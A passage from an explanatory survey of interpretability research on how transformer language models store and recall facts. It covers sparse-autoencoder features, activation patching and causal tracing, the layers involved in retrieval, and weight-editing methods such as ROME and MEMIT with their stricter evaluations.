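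This only partly resembles Quillian's program tracing a path from node to node. "Texas" in the simplified graph is a group of features that the researchers assembled by hand. The links have strengths instead of labels such as "capital of", and they hold for only one prompt. A link's strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight that sums all the direct routes between the two features, including those through attention. If the graph contains the association between Texas and Austin, it is in these links, each of which may combine numbers from many of the model's matrices.

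Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs informative enough to satisfy them for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. The features reproduce the model only roughly. After excluding the easiest prompts, the researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of a smaller test model with the transcoder, and the most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of the remaining prompts. The first graphs showed what attention moved between positions but not why it attended to those positions. Four months later, Anthropic (2025) introduced a method for breaking down attention as well.

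### Familiar names and shared languages

Some features indicate whether a model has information about something, without containing that information. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish familiar athletes or films from unfamiliar ones. Changing the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the later chat training probably reused a distinction that already existed.

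Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and declined to answer. When the researchers activated the known-name features, the model named a seemingly random sport. Michael Jordan's name activates those features without intervention, and the model answers "basketball".

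Recognising a name and recalling a fact are separate, so one can happen without the other. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and many of the successful interventions required much higher activity than normal prompts produce. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

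Terms in different languages can share features. The researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language, though this required about six times the features' normal activity.

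A broader test compared the features activated by paragraphs and by their translations. These features overlapped most in the middle layers and least at the beginning and end of the model, where it processes input and output in a particular language. The shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages. A model can therefore store an association once and still express it better in one language, which may be one reason why crawls of the same model in different languages yield different numbers of facts.

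### Looking for units in the weights

To study storage more directly, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided the weights themselves, using a measure of how sharply the error rises when a weight moves away from its trained value. They split each feed-forward matrix into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each component u vᵀ has the same form as a stored pair in a linear associative memory, with v as the key and u as the value. Its curvature is approximately λμ, where λ measures how sensitive the error is to changes along u, and μ measures how strongly the training text activates the direction v.

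Averaging curvature over many texts separates shared components from specialised ones. For example, a component with a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts would average 1, while a component with a curvature of 100 for a single memorised text and 0 for the rest would average 0.1. The second would rank lower even though it is crucial to the memorised text. The researchers tested this on an image classifier. They had given a tenth of its training images random labels, which it could only memorise. In its last layer, the directions with the highest curvature were more than twice as active for ordinary images as for the mislabelled ones.

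Merullo and colleagues then removed the components with the lowest curvature from the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model. The model recited far less of its training text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from its weights, but it could still find facts in a supplied text and did about as well on logical reasoning as before.

This suggests that recalling a fact depends on weight directions that the model hardly uses for most other text. It does not show that facts are stored separately, because arithmetic also got worse. Any skill rarely needed for the sampled text would depend on components with low average curvature.

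Beckmann (2026) argues in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that an active input feature in a neural network can trigger other features stored in its outgoing weights. This recall happens in addition to the process more often described, in which networks combine simple features into complex ones, as when an image model assembles a circle from edges. The stored association can be a fact, as the feature for Michael Jordan may trigger "basketball player", or part of a word's meaning, as a feature for "bachelor" may trigger "unmarried". It can also be false. Factual recall would then be one case of a general operation, much as a semantic network uses links for both facts and definitions.

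The same matrix multiplication can be described as combination, because each output combines many inputs, or as recall, because each input retrieves many outputs. To distinguish the two, Beckmann proposes dividing each output feature's largest incoming weight by the sum of all its incoming weights, ignoring signs. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9, which would indicate recall, and four equal weights give 0.25, which would indicate combination. Beckmann has not tested this on a trained model. The ratio also has to be computed between features rather than neurons, so it depends on the dictionary that supplies the features.

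### Whether the features belong to the model

Much of this evidence relies on dictionaries that researchers trained separately, and the training may create some of the features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each but shared only 30% of them. TopK versions depended more on the starting weights than those trained with the penalty described above. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model actually uses.

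The measured disagreement between dictionaries depends on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs up the features of two dictionaries. It counts a pair as shared if the cosine between their directions exceeds 0.7 in both the encoder, which reads the vector, and the decoder, which reconstructs it. Unrelated directions in a large model have cosines close to zero, so two features can score well below 0.7 and still be closely related.

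Ye and colleagues ask whether a dictionary is any improvement on the model's own neurons. In one of their tests, a classifier had to identify properties of unseen texts, such as sentiment, from feature or neuron activity:

| Source of the activity | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| The model's own neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Transformer with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

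The neurons did nearly as well as the learned features on this test, and the two were also similar on other measures. The autoencoders accounted for only 70% and 59% of the variation in the activations, and they split simple concepts across several features more often than the neurons did. However, an untrained transformer did almost as well on the test, so high scores are weak evidence that either neurons or features are the units a model uses.

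Ye and colleagues also found that most features in a transcoder had no similar neuron in the layer it imitates. They suggest that the transcoder may be inventing features. The same result would also be expected if the features were real, because transcoders are designed to separate concepts that are spread over many neurons, and the directions for those concepts should match no single neuron.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear when they trained another autoencoder from a different random start. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

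Together, the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise. Any three independent directions can describe a three-dimensional region. If one autoencoder learns three perpendicular directions and another learns the direction exactly between them, that direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three. It would count as unmatched even though both dictionaries describe the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs to build more stable dictionaries that accounted for as much of the variation.

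The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku also address the objection, because swapping Texas for California changed the original model's answer, not just the transcoder's. This shows that the chosen directions influence the model, but a slightly different set of directions in the same region might have worked as well. The stable features and successful interventions are therefore better evidence that a model represents Texas in a particular region of activation space than that any single dictionary entry is its node for Texas.

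## Tracing a fact through the layers

Activation patching copies whole vectors from one run of a model into another, so it doesn't require a dictionary of features, as swapping Texas features for California features does. Researchers use it to find the layer and token position at which a model has the information needed to produce an answer.

### Patching one prompt

Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German", and the same prompt about Bill Gates, which calls for "English". Patching takes three runs:

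1. The model processes the Merkel prompt, and the researcher saves the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
2. The model processes the Gates prompt, and the researcher notes the low probability of "German".
3. The model processes the Gates prompt again. After a chosen layer, the researcher overwrites the vectors at "Bill Gates" with those saved from "Angela Merkel", and the remaining layers carry on from there.

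The result is the probability of "German" in the third run. For a model with 32 layers, a typical pattern might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Vectors replaced | After layer 2 | After layer 10 | After layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the name | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| At the last word, "is" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Attention carries the information from the name to "is" somewhere between layers 10 and 30. Replacing the name's vectors after that no longer changes the model's answer.

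The first row shows 0.90 because the patch restores Merkel's name, and the other 30 layers can still look up her language. After two layers, the model may not have retrieved anything about that language. A successful patch shows that a vector contains enough information for the later layers to reach the answer, but that information may be the fact itself or only the subject's identity.

Copying a vector the other way, from the Gates run into the Merkel run, tests whether the answer depends on the vector it replaces.

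### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, an influential early version of the method, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of using a second name. If the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the noise is added to "The Space Needle", a model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored the vector at one layer and position to its original value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

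The experiment covered 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token (the "le" of "Needle") after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. This peak at the subject was a new finding. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, which was expected because the model computes its prediction from there.

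Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention.

A further test gives better evidence that the feed-forward layers help recall the fact. The researchers restored a vector as before but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Restoring a low-layer vector apparently helps only because the feed-forward layers above it process it. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

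From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward layer responds to a subject by adding properties stored in its weights, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of these layers, and tested the idea by editing the weights of one layer.

They compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records, for the edits. Each record pairs a true fact with a false alternative and includes rewordings and prompts about similar subjects. Later studies of recall, including several below, use CounterFact mainly as a source of test facts.

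### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer, but not how the information travels. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines this by preventing the final position from attending to chosen earlier words over several consecutive layers. The paper tests GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly.

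Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. This suggests that in "Beats Music is owned by", the final position first receives information about ownership and later receives information about Beats Music.

To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers scored it against the vocabulary as if it were the model's final vector. The top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, on average, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, not counting common words. The share was only about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2.

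Most of this increase depended on early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten of them in a row at the subject's last token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%. However, related words are not always facts about the subject. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

These results led to an account of recall in three stages:

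1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of its attributes.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final position.
3. Attention at the final position uses the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's vector.

In GPT-2, the model's eventual answer ranked highest in the output of at least one attention layer at the final position for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than pass on the strongest attribute.

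Some attention heads may store facts themselves. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head directly linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. The most active heads contained hundreds of such links. Geva and colleagues calculated the links from the embedding table, so they only approximate what a head does with the enriched vectors it receives.

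The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recall also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that recall in Qwen-based models depended more on attention. Nichani and colleagues had shown that either type of layer can store facts in a small transformer, so such a difference is plausible in larger models too.

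### Contributions that add up

Part of the third stage is much cruder than a precise lookup. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined this stage in Pythia 2.8B, an open model. A word's final score depends almost linearly on what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each attention head added to each word's score, and how much of that came from attending to the subject or to the relation.

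Some heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes regardless of the question. A prompt asking which country Michael Jordan is from still activates a head that promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whoever the subject is. The right answer gets support from both, as in this example for "The Colosseum is in the country of", again with invented numbers:

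| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group alone can determine the answer in this example. Another group of heads attends to both the subject and the relation, and feed-forward layers also promote answers that fit the relation. Nichani and colleagues' theoretical construction for storing facts in attention adds up associations in the same way.

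Patching experiments can miss components that contribute to additive recall. The Merkel and Gates prompts use the same relation, so any component that promotes languages in general behaves the same way in both runs. Copying its output from one run to the other changes nothing, so the component looks irrelevant even though it helps produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that compared only closely matched prompts. Their evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, and preliminary results suggest that the relation-reading heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

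### Attempts to take the lookup apart

The hardest step to explain has been how the early feed-forward layers turn a name into a set of attributes. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer one small case, Pythia 2.8B's recall of whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They first reduced the problem to a few components. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position, and five feed-forward layers then compute the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, these components were enough to identify the right sport 86% of the time.

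A linear function can't look up a combination of two names, just as it can't look up a combination of a subject and a relation. If it associates both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball, it must also associate at least one of the invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan with basketball. Some neurons must therefore respond to combinations of names.

The simplest possibility was that individual neurons each recognise complete names and add everything the model knows about those people. Three tests contradicted this:

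- Cutting the connections between the five layers made recall worse, so the layers build on each other's results.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for eight other facts about him.
- Neurons that directly promoted a sport typically did only about a quarter of the combining themselves and relied on earlier layers for the rest.

The Google DeepMind team then considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique vector, as a hash function does, and later layers map these vectors to sports. If so, a probe should fail to read the sport from the early layers. Instead, the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remained possible, but the team found this very hard to test.

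Nanda and colleagues did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and switching it off made the model noticeably worse at recalling that a player's sport was baseball. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". They concluded that researchers may do better to treat these layers as a lookup table and study its output.

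The failure is consistent with the efficient layers that Dugan and colleagues constructed, in which each weight generally depends on all the stored facts, but it doesn't prove that trained models store facts this way. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and data on 1,500 athletes may be too little to tell many possible mechanisms apart.

### More than one route to a fact

If several layers share the lookup, a model may need only some of them to recall a given fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the layers needed to recall individual facts. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts whose one-token answer that model got right.

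The "lock" operation takes the vectors at the subject's name after one layer and copies them into all later layers. Those layers can still use the name's vectors to process the rest of the prompt, but the vectors themselves no longer change. The attribute is complete at the earliest layer where the vectors can be locked and the model still answers correctly.

The "isolate" operation tests whether all the layers before that point are necessary. It sends Merkel's vectors only through a chosen set of layers, called a path, with the output of each going directly into the next. The layers in between receive vectors from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it did not need Merkel's vectors in the layers in between.

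The search for a path starts from the name's embeddings and repeatedly skips as many layers as it can while still getting the right answer. In the Merkel example, locking the name after layer 9 still gives "German". Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next successful jump is to layer 8.

| Average or share over 2,000 prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
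|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer at which the attribute is complete | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Path length, counting the embeddings as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The attribute was usually complete in the early layers of both models, although a few facts took until layer 15 or even 20. Nearly every path needed several layers. Qwen's paths skipped two layers on average, while LLaMA's skipped 0.7. Two thirds of LLaMA's paths skipped none, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA.

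To find alternative paths, the researchers let the search continue past the point where the attribute is normally complete. The search could then make much longer jumps and often bypassed the usual layers. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer.

Further tests showed that later words often depend on what they read from the subject's name before its vector is complete, not only on the completed vector. The researchers kept the completed vector but replaced the name's vectors in all earlier layers with those of the other person. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%.

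In most of the prompts the relation also comes before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The layers that process "Merkel" can therefore use the fact that the question is about a language. In the GPT-2 prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes first, so its vector can't depend on the relation. Hochman and colleagues found no strong overall effect of word order, but only a few of their prompts put the name first.

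The researchers conclude that a fact is distributed across the parameters of several layers. Their experiments show that processing a fact takes several layers, but they are weaker evidence that all of those layers store it. As the researchers note, a layer on the path may retrieve part of the attribute, prepare the vector for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. Only retrieval requires the layer to store part of the fact. The layers on a path are also necessary only for that path, and the model usually has another path to the same attribute.

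Hochman and colleagues doubt whether the alternative paths are used in normal operation. The deeper layers can compute the attribute when an intervention forces them to, but this ability may be one of the "degenerate remnants of the training process". The location of these paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's most recent vector instead of one from the Gates run, the usual paths hardly changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended almost four layers later. But the search tests only a small fraction of the possible layer combinations, so it may well miss other paths.

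### Separating the request from the content

By the end of a question, a vector may contain both what the question asks for and the answer, so patching the whole vector changes both. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate the two in questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?"

They started with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which has 36 layers. For Africa, Asia and Europe separately, they averaged the model's vectors at the end of questions about countries on that continent. The three averages define a plane, and a vector's position in this plane indicates which continent it favours.

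For the request, they subtracted the vector for a question about China from the vector for the same question about Kenya. They then removed the part of the difference that lay in the plane, along with a direction related to choosing between items listed in a prompt. Scaled to length 1, what is left is a direction r that distinguishes a request about Kenya from one about China. If h is the vector for a question and b is the midpoint between the vectors for the two countries, the strength of the request is

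*a* = r · (h − b)

Subtracting *a*r from h removes the request component, and subtracting 2*a*r reverses it, as if the question had named the other country. The researchers compared both changes with random changes of the same length.

The direction r identified the requested country in every layer and on every test question, including questions worded differently from those used to construct it. But deleting or reversing r before layer 28 had no detectable effect on the answer. Information can therefore be readable in a vector many layers before the answer depends on it, at least in this form.

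Even at layer 32, where the effect peaked, reversing r made the model prefer the other country's continent on only 15 of 96 questions. Deleting r weakened the model's preferences but changed none of them. Replacing the entire vector changed all 96, so r captures only part of what determines the answer. Reversing r at layer 32 also moved the content in layer 36 towards the wrong continent, which suggests that the request can influence what the model retrieves. The effect of deletion on later content was too uncertain to show that retrieval depends on r.

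The request and the content developed in parallel. When the request component began to grow at layer 21, the content already favoured the right continent for 70% of questions. That share rose to 97% by layer 28 and 100% by layer 33.

To compare three models, the researchers used prompts that list two countries and ask for the continent of the first or the second. Here they fitted one request direction for all pairs and tested it on 24 new ones. The figures show how much of the right answer's advantage, in log probability, the model lost beyond what the most harmful random change took away:

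| Model | Deleting the request, earlier layers | Deleting the request, later layers | Deleting the content, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.52 | −0.16 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | −0.01 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.28 | −0.15 | 13.3 |

The numbers can't be compared between models, but in each row the answer at first depends somewhat on the request direction and later only on the content. Wei and colleagues call this shift a handoff.

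The handoff was clearer in some models than in others. Gemma began to depend on the content while it still depended on the request. In Llama, the request's effects were small, appeared only in scattered layers, and varied with the countries used to fit the direction. In Qwen, the result depended on how the researchers defined the request. When they built a separate direction for each pair of countries, deleting it still harmed the answer in the last five layers. These deletions also changed the vector about five times as much, which may explain some of the difference. The handoff therefore applies to one measure of the request, not to everything the model represents about it.

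The content measure seems to capture more than a preference for a particular word. The researchers fitted it to questions answered with "Africa" or "Asia", then applied the same change to questions that required "African" or "Asian". The answers shifted accordingly in all three models. The change rarely transferred when the prompt defined arbitrary codes for the continents, such as "dax" for Africa. These results cover a single relation with three possible answers, fitted on six countries.

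Hochman and colleagues found the attribute complete at about layer 8 in a 36-layer Qwen model. In Wei and colleagues' Qwen model, also with 36 layers, deleting the content affected answers only from layer 27. Hochman and colleagues measured at the name, while Wei and colleagues measured at the end of the question. The three-stage account predicts a delay between these positions, although the models and questions also differed.

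### Why availability does not locate storage

Patching can show by which layer a vector contains enough information to produce an answer, but not which weights store the fact. For example, in one hypothetical model, layer 5 adds the Seattle direction at "Needle", and attention in layer 30 only copies it. In another, layer 5 only combines the tokens into a single code for the tower, and the weights of an attention head in layer 30 turn this code into "Seattle". Restoring the vector at "Needle" after layer 5 brings back the answer in both models, even though the first stores the fact in layer 5 and the second stores it in layer 30.

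Reading the subject's vector before layer 30 helps to tell the two models apart, because only the first model's vector contains Seattle by then. Geva and colleagues found evidence for both arrangements in GPT-2. The subject's vector contains many attributes by the middle layers, and some later attention heads link names to answers in their own weights.

Switching off a component can understate its role in storing a fact. Hochman and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which other parts of a model took over when researchers disabled the usual ones. A layer could therefore store a fact even if the model still answers correctly with that layer disabled.

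Patching is also coarse. Causal tracing pointed to a range of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, each with about 20 million weights, but it can't show which of those weights hold a given fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't even reliably identify the best layer to edit (summarised in Kowshik and Feucht's *Factual Association*, 2024).

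## Changing and deleting facts in the weights

If certain weights store a fact, changing them should change the fact and whatever follows from it, but nothing else. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome in a semantic network means redirecting one link. The tower keeps its height, and a search for the country it stands in now leads to Italy. Model editing tries to do the same in a transformer by changing selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. Meng and colleagues developed the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test their conclusion from causal tracing that middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject.

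### How ROME and MEMIT work

ROME treats W_out, the second feed-forward matrix of one middle layer, as a linear associative memory. The key is the activity of the layer's hidden units at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the matrix adds to the residual stream there. Moving the Eiffel Tower takes three steps:

1. **Choose the key.** The model reads 50 short random texts, each followed by "Eiffel Tower". The average activity of the hidden units at "Tower" is the key k*.
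2. **Find the value.** With the weights fixed, gradient descent searches for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when v* replaces the layer's output at "Tower". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
3. **Join them.** ROME changes W_out, here called W, into a matrix W′ for which W′k* = v*.

The simplest such change adds the missing part of the value, multiplied by the key:

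W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

In the small memory with the Space Needle, the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben, the keys are orthogonal and have length 1. Looking up the Eiffel Tower gives Paris, (0, 1, 0, 0), and the new value is Rome, (0, 0, 0, 1), so the difference is (0, −1, 0, 1). The change empties the row for Paris and writes the tower's key into the row for Rome. Because the keys are orthogonal, looking up the other two landmarks gives the same cities as before.

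The edit also affects facts whose keys overlap with the tower's. Suppose the memory correctly places the Louvre in Paris, and the Louvre's key has an overlap of 0.6 with the tower's. The edit then lowers the Louvre's score for Paris from 1 to 0.4 and raises its score for Rome from 0 to 0.6, so the memory now wrongly places the Louvre in Rome.

To limit this, ROME uses Wikipedia text to estimate which keys the layer usually receives and summarises them in a matrix C = Σ k kᵀ. The full formula replaces k*ᵀ with (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ and k* · k* with k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Of all the changes that give exactly v* for k*, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the usual keys.

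The relation comes after the name, so the key encodes only the subject. The new value therefore has to encode both the new city and everything else the layer contributes about the tower, and only the penalty in the second step protects that other information.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. For every fact, MEMIT finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference from the current vector, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Within a layer, one calculation covers all the facts:

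Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes the layer should make for them. C₀ stands for the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects existing facts. Unlike ROME, MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts to reduce damage to the old ones.

### Early scores and stricter tests

In the original tests on CounterFact, an edit counted as a success if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, the true answer had to remain more probable.

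| GPT-J on CounterFact | New answer ahead | New answer ahead, reworded prompt | Neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, a single edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME began to deteriorate at about 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, it scored the same as random guessing between the two answers would.

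Comparing two probabilities is a lenient test, because a model can give Rome a higher probability than Paris and still write something else. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let the models answer freely. Earlier tests had supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step and cut the answer off at the right length. ROME's success rate with Llama 3 8B was 98.7% by the older procedure and 69.1% by the stricter one. Under the stricter procedure, six editing methods averaged only 38.5% on Llama 2, though two very low scores pulled the average down.

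Many of the failures began with the right answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. This edit had installed the fact but damaged the model's ability to stop. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues likewise found, in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, that the quality of longer texts was only very weakly related to an edit's score on short completions.

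*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) attributes most of the apparent success of model editing to shortcuts. It tests edited models with negated questions, for which the new answer would be wrong. If an edit makes "Rome" likely after any mention of the Eiffel Tower, the model will also say "Rome" when asked where the tower is not.

### Editing layers that tracing does not single out

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best in about the same layers of GPT-2 XL that causal tracing had pointed to, and they took the match as confirmation that those layers store facts. They compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

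They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each, they measured how much of the right answer's probability tracing restored at a given layer, then edited the fact at that layer. They repeated this for nine of the model's 28 layers. Their score for an edit was the share of the possible gain that it achieved:

(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. If storage determined where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should have been easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 changed them without difficulty.

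Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict an edit's score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain apart from the difference between the last layer and the others. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and set four further tasks, which included erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the model had to produce the true answer from a noisy version of the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself.

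Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. Their hypothesis is this: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add the Paris direction to the vector at "Tower" with a strength of 4. If an edit makes layer 6 add the Rome direction with a strength of 10, and the layers in between leave it intact, attention later copies both to the end of the prompt and the model answers Rome, even though the weights that supply Paris have not changed. ROME only needs to change something that every answer about the tower has to pass through, such as the vector at the last token of its name.

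*Everything is Editable* (2024) found that MEMIT's success hardly depended on which five consecutive layers it changed, and concluded that knowledge is distributed throughout the network. But if an edit can override a fact from almost anywhere in the network, the result would be the same even if a single layer stored the fact.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the override inside edited models. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward output favoured the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had favoured the original one before the edit. Later attention layers contributed far more to the new answer's score, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits "hijack" attention, but they measured how much each attention layer adds to the answer's score, which would rise even if the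 heads attended to the same words as before and copied a stronger signal. Either way, an abnormally strong signal fits an override better than it fits replacing one stored value with another of the same size.

### What else changes when the tower moves

After ROME edits GPT-2 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model can write that the tower is "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy", so the edit affects much more than the sentence used to make it. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that this depends heavily on naming the tower. When prompted about a famous sight in Rome, the model writes about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still places the Eiffel Tower there. Similarly, an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English had no effect when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

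These failures occur because the changed weights respond to the key at "Eiffel Tower", which a question about Paris never produces. Meng and colleagues had noted that each direction of a fact needs its own edit, which matches the finding from experiments on the reversal curse that the two directions are stored separately.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the consequences of edits systematically. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions about facts the model had known beforehand. In terms of the tower, their tests would include whether it is now in Italy, whether a description of it leads to Rome, and whether it has kept its height. The results for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of facts, were poor:

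| Test | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | A new brother also has the subject as a sibling | 26.5% |
| Combination with a fact about the new answer | The profession of the new sibling | 37.9% |
| Combination with a fact that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of a record label | 37.7% |
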